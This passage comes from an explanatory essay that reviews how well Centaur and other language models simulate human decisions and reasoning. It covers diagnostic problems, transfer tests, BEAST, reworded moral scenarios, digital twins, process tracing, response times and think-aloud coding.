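Binz and colleagues had already run their own open-loop simulations, which they call "a much stronger test" than forecasting, citing Palminteri and colleagues. They report that Centaur passed this test on three tasks.

In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 in both groups. An ordinary statistical test can fail to find a difference because there is too little data, so the researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. The difference was reliably smaller than 3 points in either direction (p = 0.02). That margin is generous, at slightly more than one standard deviation. The difference of 1.34 points is nearly half a standard deviation, which would put Centaur's average run ahead of about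 two thirds of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

An information bonus measures how strongly a player favours the less familiar machine beyond what its payouts so far justify. Centaur's bonuses, estimated for each run, were similar to people's. Many other language models show no such tendency to explore.

The two-step task tests whether Centaur reproduces both the average player's behaviour and the differences between players. Suppose a player's spaceship usually flies to the red planet but this time lands on the blue one, where the player finds treasure. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, whereas one who plans will take the other, because it usually goes to the blue planet. Some of Centaur's runs looked like pure repetition, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as in people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* accepts this match but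 points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning.

This is more impressive than matching an average, because every run used the same model with the same parameters. The differences between runs must come from the random draws. A run whose early choices happen to look like planning probably continues that way, because Centaur processes its own earlier choices as it would a person's. The same tendency could explain why some runs in the reversal task got stuck on one machine.

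In the social prediction game, participants guess how other players will act in four economic games. Some of those players are people, and others are artificial agents with matched statistics. Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about the people and 35 per cent about the agents. Human participants had also found the agents harder to predict, but this likeness is weaker evidence than the other two simulations because one would expect a model trained to predict people to do better with people.

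### Two accounts of the horizon task

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur plays the horizon task much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues report that it doesn't. Both could be right, because the two groups compared different statistics.

A player's average reward does not show when she explored. Suppose one machine gives 60 points on average and the other gives 50. A player who chooses the better machine 70 per cent of the time on each of her six free choices averages 57 points. So does a player who explores first and chooses it 50, 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85 per cent of the time, but only her choices show the rise that Namazova and colleagues were looking for.

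The information bonus is more relevant, but Binz and colleagues don't say whether Centaur's bonus was larger in games with more choices ahead. If Centaur favours the unfamiliar machine equally in long and short games, its bonuses could look human overall without showing a horizon effect. It would then explore about as much as people do, but without one of their reasons, which is that they will have time to use what they learn.

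The two teams also summarised their runs differently. Binz and colleagues compared the spread of scores across individual runs, while Namazova and colleagues averaged 31 simulated participants at each point in the game. An average can look flat when some runs show an effect and others show its opposite. Differences in the prompts are harder to assess because the Methods section of the Centaur paper does not describe how its simulations presented the task, for example whether a run covered one game or a whole series. Namazova and colleagues used the wording from Centaur's training data, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the failure. Someone could settle the matter by estimating the bonus separately for long and short games in every run and comparing the difference with people's.

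Rmus and colleagues later tested Centaur against 97 people on very short versions of three tasks. They measured habits such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win, and expressed the difference from people as an average Cohen's d. Centaur was close to people at deciding how many tiles to uncover before making a judgement (0.15), further away in a gambling game with four decks of cards (0.42), and furthest in card sorting (0.76), where Namazova and colleagues had also found it weak. Its average of 0.44 was still much closer to people than the averages of three general-purpose assistants from 2025, which ranged from 1.07 to 1.65. A classifier trained to tell people from other models classified 44 per cent of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with at most 8 per cent of the assistants'. But these tasks last ten trials or fewer, so small errors have little time to build up.

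### What a model shows by behaving like a person

Suppose a model playing alone reliably changes machines soon after the swap, and stays on the same machine in runs without a swap. It has no person's choices to copy, so it must be responding to the payouts, which are also a reason people change machines. The repetition model's forecasts, by contrast, reflected the payouts only because the participant had responded to them.

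But a model that responds to the payouts doesn't necessarily use the same procedure as a person. For instance, it could keep a running estimate of each machine's value, or infer from several failures in a row that the machines have swapped.

Developers can also train a model to pass this kind of test. Rmus and colleagues had small models play through whole simulated sessions during training, and penalised them when habits such as repeating a choice after a win differed from the human average. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from a distance of 0.86 from human behaviour to 0.06, far closer than Centaur. When they trained it on some habits and measured others in the same task, the distance was 0.32. The distance was 0.73 on tasks it hadn't been trained on, not much better than without this training. The model had learned particular habits in particular tasks, but very little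 of whatever produces those habits in people.

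## Changing the problem so that different reasons lead to different choices

A model that has learned a person's habits can match her choices as long as the problems stay the same. To find out why she makes those choices, a researcher can change the problem so that her possible reasons would lead to different choices.

### Two pairs of products that separate three strategies

Take the shopper from the beginning, who has ratings from four experts who are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. If we write a product's ratings as four digits, starting with the best expert's, two pairs of products are enough to tell the three strategies apart:

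| Strategy | A = 1001, B = 0111 | A = 1000, B = 0011 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best expert who distinguishes them | A | A |
| Weight the ratings | B (0.6 to 0.5) | A (0.4 to 0.3) |
| Count the ratings | B (3 to 2) | B (2 to 1) |

These are diagnostic problems, on which rival accounts of how people decide predict different choices. Each of the three strategies gives a different pair of answers. A shopper who answers A and then B fits none of them, so she has either made a mistake or is choosing in some other way.

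Asking more than once reduces the effect of slips. If she departs from her strategy 10 per cent of the time, there is only an 81 per cent chance that both answers follow it. If she sees each pair five times, presented differently each time, and the researcher takes her majority answer to each, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

Diagnostic problems are rare, so researchers have to look for them. Four ratings allow 16 different products, which form 120 pairs. Weighting the ratings and following the best expert lead to opposite choices in only three of those pairs.

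Suppose a researcher tests a weighting model on a participant who always follows the best expert. The test has 100 problems. All the strategies agree on 90 of them, and the other ten are like the pair 1001 and 0111. The model predicts the participant's choices with 90 per cent accuracy, but it is wrong on all ten problems that could have revealed her strategy. If it gives the option it predicts a probability of 0.9 on every problem, its average negative log-likelihood is 0.325, which is better than the 0.693 from guessing. On the ten diagnostic problems alone, its average is 2.303, far worse than guessing.

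A model can make this kind of error and still have an excellent average. Centaur's loss in one experiment with products and expert ratings was 0.06. It can't have been wrong at 90 per cent confidence on a tenth of the problems, because that alone would have added 0.23. But being wrong with the same confidence on three problems in 120 adds only 0.058, so in an even sample of all the pairs, a model could in principle score 0.06 and still be wrong every time the two strategies disagree.

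Researchers can use diagnostic problems to test a predictor as well as people. They could give Centaur the records of two shoppers, one who weights the ratings and one who follows the best expert, and have it forecast each shopper's choice between 1000 and 0110, a pair that appears in neither record. If Centaur has inferred their strategies, it should forecast 0110 for the shopper who weights the ratings and 1000 for the other. As a control, they could delete the diagnostic problems from both records. The records would then be the same apart from slips, so Centaur should no longer be able to distinguish the shoppers.

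### Letting a computer find the problems

A computer can instantly check all 120 pairs of products and list those on which two strategies disagree. It can do the same for two models that nobody fully understands, because it only needs their predictions. Researchers call the problems on which the models disagree "controversial stimuli".

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applied the idea to language models. Many such models assign probabilities to sentences, and these probabilities help to predict how acceptable people find a sentence. Quite different models can predict acceptability about equally well for ordinary sentences. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of sentences on which two models strongly disagreed, with one model assigning a higher probability to the first sentence and the other to the second. They then asked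 people which sentence was more probable.

There are too many sentences to check them all, so the researchers either searched an existing collection of text for controversial pairs or repeatedly altered natural sentences until the models disagreed. They found such pairs for all the common classes of language model, and could then distinguish models that had seemed equally human-like.

The method is efficient because every answer counts against one of the two models. But it only compares the models researchers include, so the better one may still be a poor account of people. Sentences altered to make two models disagree can also become so odd that researchers learn little from them about how people handle normal language. Researchers can run the test without understanding the models, and for the same reason the result doesn't explain why the worse model was wrong.

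### When people's reasons change

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not rely on patterns in past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because those patterns came from decisions people made under the old policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might accept more inflation to create jobs. But once employers and workers expect the inflation, they will build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs may not last.

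The same thing can happen to a predictor of shoppers. At first, shoppers who weight the ratings and shoppers who follow the best expert both prefer 1000 to 0011. Suppose a manufacturer then starts paying the best expert for good reviews, and the shoppers know that she is now right only 55 per cent of the time. Her approval gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.4, so shoppers who weight the ratings now prefer 0011, by 0.3 to 0.05. Shoppers who follow the best expert now consult her last, because the other experts are more accurate, and they also prefer 0011. A predictor that has learned only that shoppers tend to buy what this expert likes will still predict 1000. To predict the change, it would have to represent why they listened to her.

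Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as what people want. Richens and Everitt proved a related result, that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. But it doesn't follow from either argument that economists' existing models meet these requirements. A model that attributes the wrong reasons to people can fail after a change just as badly as one that attributes none.

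### Whether economic theories transfer better

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this on choices involving risk. Participants stated the certainty equivalent of a lottery, which is the sure amount of money they consider as good as the lottery. The researchers fitted each model to some groups of participants and used it to predict the answers of other groups.

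Researchers compared two economic models, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, with two general-purpose algorithms. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression predicts from people's answers to similar lotteries. The researchers called these algorithms black boxes because they contain no explicit economic ideas.

A model's score on a new group is its error divided by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to that group. A score of 1 therefore means that a model fitted elsewhere did as well as the best method fitted to the group itself.

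When the training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes did slightly better than prospect theory for most groups. On new groups, the random forest matched prospect theory in its best cases but did much worse in its bad ones. The middle 90 per cent of scores, where lower is better, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

The black boxes transferred much better to new people than to new problems. When the researchers used only groups that had received the same lotteries, the black boxes and the economic models transferred about equally well. In a later version of the paper, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) ensured that the training and test lotteries never overlapped, and the economic models' advantage grew.

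A random forest predicts by averaging answers in its training data. If nobody in those data valued a lottery at more than $100, the forest cannot predict a higher value for any lottery, even one that always pays at least $1,000. Expected utility theory can predict a higher value because it calculates the value from the prizes and their probabilities.

This supports the view that a model benefits from including what people care about, in this case the prizes and their probabilities. It is weaker evidence about the steps people take in deciding. Prospect theory could transfer well because it includes a few correct general facts, such as that people want more money, even if nobody carries out its calculations.

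The results also do not carry over directly to Centaur. The random forest started with no knowledge of lotteries, unlike the language model behind Centaur. On the Maggie's farm task, the specialised psychological model, rather than Centaur, transferred badly.

### Adding a theory to a learning algorithm

Researchers can use both approaches. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to predict how people choose between lotteries. Competitors received people's choices on 210 problems and had to predict the choices on 60 new ones. Twenty teams submitted models in time.

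The winner used a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains that BEAST simulates 4,000 people. Each simulated person adds the difference between the lotteries' estimated average payoffs, the difference between a few outcomes imagined for each lottery, and random noise.

Suppose one of these simulated people can have 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4. The risky option is worth 3.2 points on average, so it starts 0.2 ahead. She then imagines playing it three times. If she imagines three wins, its lead grows by another point and she takes it. If she imagines two wins and a loss, the average is 2.67, and this shortfall of 0.33 outweighs the 0.2 lead, so she takes the certain points. Ignoring noise, and assuming she imagines outcomes as often as they occur, she takes the risky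 option only when all three imagined plays are wins, which happens 51 per cent of the time. She therefore chooses the option with the lower average payoff almost half the time, even though she estimates both averages correctly.

The winning team gave a machine-learning algorithm BEAST's prediction for each problem, along with 13 features drawn from the psychological mechanisms in the theory. The algorithm, gradient boosting, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Plonsky and colleagues measured accuracy by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model did:

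| Competition entry | People needed |
|---|---|
| Winner, BEAST with gradient boosting | 23.7 |
| Best entry without machine learning, largely derived from BEAST | 22.7 |
| Only entry without any behavioural theory | 15.2 |

The theory contributed much more than the machine learning. The gap between the top two entries was too small to rule out chance, and the winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's. The entry without a theory came sixteenth, but the training set was small, and a learning algorithm gains the most from a theory when it has little data.

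In the published version, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) name the winning model BEAST-GB and test it on larger datasets. It predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also generalised to unseen experimental settings, where its predictions were better than those made by carrying over the results from another setting.

Theory has been less useful for lotteries described in words instead of numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) combined BEAST with language models in three ways, one of which was to train them first on 20,000 numerical problems labelled with BEAST's predictions. Models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models that relied on it. Combinations of theory and machine learning still predicted best when the lotteries were numerical. BEAST needs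 the prizes and probabilities as inputs, and a description in words may leave those vague.

BEAST's success also shows that the choice of test problems can favour a theory. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) found that prospect theory did very well on problems researchers had systematically designed by hand, but that BEAST matched or beat it on randomly selected problems when predicting the choices of new people. This complicates the case for diagnostic problems, because many of the classic ones were designed to demonstrate effects that prospect theory later described, and so they favour it. A random set is fairer in that respect, but it may contain few problems on which the theories disagree. Searching by computer for problems on which two named theories disagree avoids both faults, provided that neither theory's supporters control the search.

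The two theories also give different reasons for the same choices. In prospect theory, people distort both the probabilities and the size of the prizes. BEAST doesn't assume this, and explains much of the same behaviour by the outcomes people happen to imagine. Agassi and Plonsky think BEAST's success casts doubt on earlier conclusions about the mechanisms behind risky choice. It does, but BEAST's accurate predictions don't prove that people imagine a few outcomes, just as prospect theory's didn't prove that people distort probabilities.

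### A few words that change the meaning

A researcher can also remove the reason for a judgement while leaving most of the text unchanged. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this with moral judgements in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and wrote a second version of each, changing as few words as possible to alter the meaning. In one case they changed only a single letter.

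They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and gave each of them either the original or the reworded scenarios. Participants rated every action from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models, including Centaur and the Llama model it came from, received the same instructions and some sample ratings, and rated everything ten times. The following ratings are averages, and GPT-4o-mini is another OpenAI model:

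| Scenario (change in brackets) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him (shave him) | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner (its key) | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

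In the original version, cutting off the man's beard was wrong because it humiliated him. In the new version nobody is humiliated, and people no longer object. GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changes, so the humiliation did not produce it. The model's rating did change when the cats were replaced with rats, but not enough to indicate approval of the traps.

Across all 30 scenarios, the models differed considerably:

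| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The correlations of 0.99 on the original scenarios show only that the models could tell good deeds from bad ones. People rated 16 of the actions at 2.4 or above and the other 14 at about −2 or below, so someone who gave one number to every good deed and another to every bad one would also have reached a correlation of 0.99.

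If the same two-number rater missed the changes in the reworded scenarios and repeated his earlier ratings, they would have a correlation of 0.52 with people's new judgements. GPT-4o-mini did no better than this baseline, at 0.53. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better, so they must have responded to some of the change in meaning, but training on ten million human choices gave Centaur no advantage over Llama here.

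Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar strings of words rather than to similar meanings. This fits GPT-4o-mini well but is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings changed by more than half as much as people's did. To show that these two models still differed from people, the researchers fitted a line predicting each item's rating after rewording from its original rating. Separate lines for people and Centaur fitted the data better than a shared line (p = 0.003), and the result for Llama was similar.

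Some of that difference may come from how odd the new scenarios are. People rated blocking one's wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens" at −0.06 on average, and their ratings were more spread out than for the original scenario. An average near zero can mean that some people thought the action harmless and others thought it wrong, so a model that agreed with either group would be far from the average. The models had no good reason to treat the odd words as typing errors, though, because the instructions stated that the words were intentional.

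The study is also small, and it tested models that are old or modest by 2026 standards. It still refutes the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words, because one clear failure is enough. Supporting the title's claim about language models in general would require the same test on newer models.

### Models of particular people

Changes may be hardest for a predictor when it must know what motivates a particular person. Companies now sell digital twins, language models set up to answer as specific individuals would. To make such models easier to test, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, abilities and economic preferences. Early results suggested that twins built from these answers could predict both individuals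 and groups well.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Each person's twin was the language model GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt, and it answered the same new questions as the person.

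How well the twins seem to predict people depends heavily on the measure. To calculate individual accuracy, Peng and colleagues divide the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. Correlation measures how closely higher answers from people go with higher answers from their twins. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If their twins all answer 3, the accuracy is 0.80 and the group's average is exactly right, but the twins' answers don't show which people answered higher or lower. If the twins answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 instead, the correlation is perfect, but the accuracy is only 0.67 and the twins' average is two points too high.

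| What the model received about each person | Individual accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent sounds good until one sees that random answers get 63. The full set of answers gave no reliable improvement in accuracy over 14 facts such as age, income and political party. It did help the model to rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between them. (The model that knew nothing about anyone has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

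The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model that had no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

For groups, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error expected from surveying about ten people. That may be enough for a rough first idea of public opinion, but the twins are much less useful for finding out who holds which opinion.

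Twins also have a noise ceiling, because their correlation with people depends partly on how predictable the people are (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, 2026). If people's answers to the same question on two occasions have a correlation of 0.64, even a model that perfectly captured everything stable about them could reach only the square root of that, 0.80. But for the twins' correlation of 0.197 to be the limit, the two sets of answers would need a correlation of only about 0.04, so noise is unlikely to be the main problem.

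The 500 answers about other matters may also contain little that bears on the new questions. Fitting a conventional statistical model to the same answers would show how much relevant information they contain. Background facts hardly improved Binz and colleagues' predictions either. A person's earlier choices in the same task are more useful because they show how she handles that kind of problem, which a personality questionnaire may not.

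Other twins might do better, though the best correlation Peng and colleagues reached after trying several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.232, with a less random setting of GPT-4.1. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older Llama model or because the prompts differed from its training data.

The twins were also too rational and too well informed. They tended to know the right answer to factual questions when their human counterparts didn't, and they failed to show two known biases in how people choose between products. A third bias is the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on the classic result. If so, the twins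 kept the default because they had learned how that experiment turns out, not for the reasons people keep it.

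## Comparing the steps and not only the answers

Two procedures that reach the same answer can differ in how long they take, which information they use first, and where they tend to go wrong. People's procedures must also work within the limits of their memory, and people can often describe parts of what they are doing as they go. Psychologists use this evidence to choose between accounts of how people decide that predict the same choices, and some now look for the same kinds of evidence in language models.

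### Which problems are hard

In *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn proposes testing whether two systems share a procedure by checking whether the problems that take one longer also take the other longer. Absolute speed doesn't matter, since a computer could go through the same steps as a pupil a million times faster.

A pupil doing long multiplication needs four single-digit products for 17 × 24 and four for 91 × 24, so the two take about equally long. A machine that adds up 24s always gets the right answer, but it needs 16 additions for the first and 90 for the second, so the second takes it more than five times as long. The times show that the machine doesn't multiply as the pupil does.

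The criterion is better at ruling out a shared procedure than confirming one. Serial and parallel searches of memory can produce identical response times, so the same problems can be hard for two systems that work differently. The criterion also assumes that the relative difficulty of the basic operations is similar in both systems. A pupil who hesitates over 7 × 8 but not 2 × 2 will find some multiplications harder than others, while a machine that follows the same steps with a perfect times table will not.

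### What people look up before they choose

In process tracing, an experimenter hides each piece of information behind a box on a screen. The participant opens a box by moving the mouse over it, and the computer records which boxes she opens, in what order and for how long.

This can separate two shoppers whom no set of choices could tell apart: the one who follows the best expert who distinguishes the products, and the one who adds up the ratings with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the best expert's two ratings differ, the shopper who follows him can stop after opening two boxes. The shopper who adds up everything has to open all eight. (If she noticed that the remaining ratings could no longer change the result, she might stop early too, and the boxes would not give her away.)

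The best-known use of the method concerns the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006 to explain how people choose between gambles. When each gamble has two possible gains, a person using the heuristic first compares the smaller gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, she takes the gamble whose smaller gain is higher. If not, she compares the probabilities of the smaller gains. If these differ by at least 10 percentage points, she takes the gamble where the smaller gain is less likely. Otherwise she takes the gamble with the largest gain.

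| | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 40 points (70%) | 10 points (30%) |
| Gamble B | 50 points (50%) | 8 points (50%) |

The smaller gains here differ by 2 points, which is less than a tenth of 50, so she compares their probabilities next. These differ by 20 percentage points, so she takes A. Someone who works out the average payoffs also takes A, because it averages 31 points and the other option averages 29.

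But the two procedures should leave different records. A person working out an average has to combine each gain with its probability, so she should move back and forth between those two boxes. A person using the heuristic should compare like with like across the gambles, such as the smaller gain in one with the smaller gain in the other. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested this in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008) and found that people frequently moved between a gain and its probability within one gamble, which someone using the heuristic would have no reason to do.

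The heuristic had predicted choices well in several sets of problems, so this is a clear case of a rule that fits choices but fails as a process account. That doesn't mean people calculate averages. They may just read each gamble as a unit, and opening a box doesn't prove that its contents affected the choice. The first few moves are especially hard to interpret, because even someone who uses the heuristic has to find the largest gain before she knows what a tenth of it is. In their reply, Brandstätter and colleagues agreed that a process account must make predictions about the process, and argued that how well any strategy predicts depends on how difficult the choice is.

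Researchers can study a language model's search in a similar way if the model has to request information. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, gave people and a range of language models a task that separates collecting evidence from using it to reach a decision, and compared both with near-optimal policies. Extended written reasoning greatly improved how the models used the evidence. The separation matters because two systems could make equally good decisions even if one collected too little evidence and the other collected plenty but used it badly.

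Centaur's transcripts of the product experiment include all the ratings before each choice, so they contain no search to compare with a person's. A transcript of an experiment with boxes would allow a harder test, in which Centaur predicts which box the person opens next.

### Whether delays add up

James Townsend, who had shown how closely the predictions of serial and parallel models can match, later worked with Georgie Nozawa on a way to tell the models apart. In their double factorial design (1995), the experimenter slows each of two checks separately and examines whether the delays add up.

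Suppose a person has to detect two dots, and that checking a dot takes 100 milliseconds if it is bright and 150 if it is dim. These illustrative figures give the following total times:

| How the person checks | Both bright | Only dot 1 dim | Only dot 2 dim | Both dim | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, needs both | 200 | 250 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| One at a time, stops after dot 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 0 |
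| Both at once, needs both | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| Both at once, needs only the faster | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | +50 |

The contrast is the time with both dots dim, minus the two times with one dim dot, plus the time with both bright. If a person checks the dots one after the other, the contrast is zero, because the delay from one dim dot doesn't affect the delay from the other. If she checks both at once and needs both results, the contrast is negative, because a second dim dot adds no delay while she is already waiting for the first. If she also checks both at once but needs only the faster result, the contrast is positive, because she is slowed only when both dots are dim. The time she takes to press the button is the same in all four conditions, so it cancels out.

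Real response times vary from trial to trial, so Townsend and Nozawa compared whole distributions as well as averages. Comparing distributions also separates the two kinds of serial checking. The design is called "double" because it also varies whether one dot or both appear, which shows whether having two dots to check slows the person down.

The method assumes that dimming a dot slows only the check on that dot. A parallel model in which the checks share a fixed capacity breaks this assumption, because when one check finishes, the other speeds up. If the checks finish at random times with the averages above, this model's average totals are 200, 250, 250 and 300, the same as in serial checking. A contrast of zero therefore does not rule out every parallel model, though a contrast clearly different from zero is still strong evidence against serial processing.

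### Centaur has no response times of its own

A test of this kind needs a system that takes longer when it has more to do. Centaur passes its input through the same layers for every response, whether the choice is hard or easy. Binz and colleagues therefore predicted people's response times from Centaur's uncertainty instead of its processing time.

The researchers relied on Hick's law, under which response times increase linearly with entropy. The entropy of a forecast is −Σ p ln p, summed over the options. It is 0.693 when two options are equally likely and 0.325 when one of them has a probability of 0.9. For each response, the researchers used the logarithm of the entropy to predict the logarithm of the response time.

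The 87 per cent of variance explained is a conditional R², which counts everything the statistical model accounts for, including stable differences between groups in the data, such as some participants being slow throughout. Centaur's uncertainty alone may explain much less. The comparison with Llama is more informative, because it shows that fine-tuning made the entropies better predictors of response times.

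Even a perfect result would have been little evidence about steps, because the entropy measures how unsure Centaur is of what a person will answer. Careful people nearly all answer 408 to 17 × 24, so a good forecast has an entropy near zero, but they need a while to work it out. When asked to call heads or tails, they answer at once, although the entropy is close to its maximum. Problems like these, where the more predictable answer takes longer, would test whether Centaur has captured anything about how long thinking takes.

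A model's layers may offer a better comparison. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (2025) compares how a model's internal states change from layer to layer with measures of human processing. It suggests that AI models could serve as black boxes that turn stimuli into responses and "potentially also as explicit processing models".

### Remembering 256 digits

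Critics have found that Centaur behaves least like people on tasks where memory and speed limit human performance. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur has not faced severe tests, that is, tests it would probably fail if it did not work as people do. An average score over many trials does not show whether Centaur reproduces the particular effects psychologists use to decide between theories. Results from the horizon task support this objection. Centaur predicted people's choices but, in one team's simulations, did not show the effect the task was designed to measure.

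They also argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment or in response to absurd instructions. For example, in the digit-span task, people see a list of digits and repeat it, usually managing about seven. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, a letter that Bowers co-wrote, that Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly.

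Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, so Centaur had trained on records of people forgetting digits. But the whole list is still in its input when it answers, and language models copy text easily. Its training data presumably contained no lists of hundreds of digits from which it could learn that people can't recall lists that long.

How bad this is depends partly on how the researchers produced Centaur's answers. If they drew each digit at random using Centaur's probabilities, Centaur must have given the correct digit a probability close to 100 per cent every time. Even a probability of 99 per cent for each correct digit would produce a perfect list only 8 per cent of the time. If they always took the most probable digit, a perfect list is weaker evidence against Centaur, because the correct digit can be the most probable one at every position even for a person who will get many of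 them wrong. Either way, a perfect list is not a realistic simulation of an ordinary participant.

The other demonstration concerns speed. In the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reported that critics had obtained superhuman reaction times from Centaur. ArnoldIT (2025), a technology blog, quotes the article as saying that Centaur "could be prompted" to respond in 1 millisecond. Centaur has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so this was presumably a number it wrote as its answer. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, and they can't respond in 1 millisecond even when instructed to.

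The reaction-time result is a clearer failure than the one Liu and Ding reported. They criticised Centaur for ignoring an absurd instruction, always to answer J, but a model that predicts people well would ignore it. Such a model would also ignore the absurd instruction in the reaction-time test, which Centaur obeyed.

A defender of Centaur could argue that any model goes wrong this far from its training data. That would defend Centaur as a predictor of behaviour in fairly ordinary experiments, but not the claim that it can simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in words. Memory limits also influence which procedure people use. A shopper who cannot keep eight ratings in mind has a good reason to follow only the best expert, but that reason does not apply to a system that can hold hundreds of digits.

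The last objection from Bowers and colleagues would remain even if Centaur passed these tests. Its makers could train it on people's attempts at very long lists, and it might then forget as people do, but psychologists would learn nothing from this about why people forget. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time by entirely different means. Bowers and colleagues still consider Psych-101 valuable for training and testing models.

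### What people say while they think

Psychologists can also ask people to say what they are thinking as they work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon based early computer models of problem solving on think-aloud transcripts, but coding them by hand took so long that most studies had only a few participants.

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding of think-aloud recordings. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. For example, 4, 6, 7 and 7 can be combined as (7 − 7 + 4) × 6. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the person considered, in order. The team removed some trials, including those in which people said nothing useful, which left 4,947 trials from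 541 people.

Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand as a check, taking just over eight hours on average. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours, whereas Claude coded it in less than two hours for $74. Claude's graphs agreed with the human coders' graphs somewhat less than the coders' graphs agreed with each other, so individual graphs can be wrong even where the overall patterns are sound.

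People solved only 20 per cent of the problems that require division, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The answers alone do not show whether people who failed had tried to divide and got lost, or had never thought of it. In the transcripts, 47 per cent of the people who failed a problem that needed division never mentioned dividing. Some may have considered it silently, but the number is large enough to suggest that much of the difficulty lies in thinking of what to try.

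Working backwards also seemed to help. People solved 65 per cent of problems when they set themselves one subgoal, such as finding two numbers that multiply to 24, and 53 per cent when they set none. This result is less certain because it weakened or disappeared when two other language models, which made more errors, did the coding.

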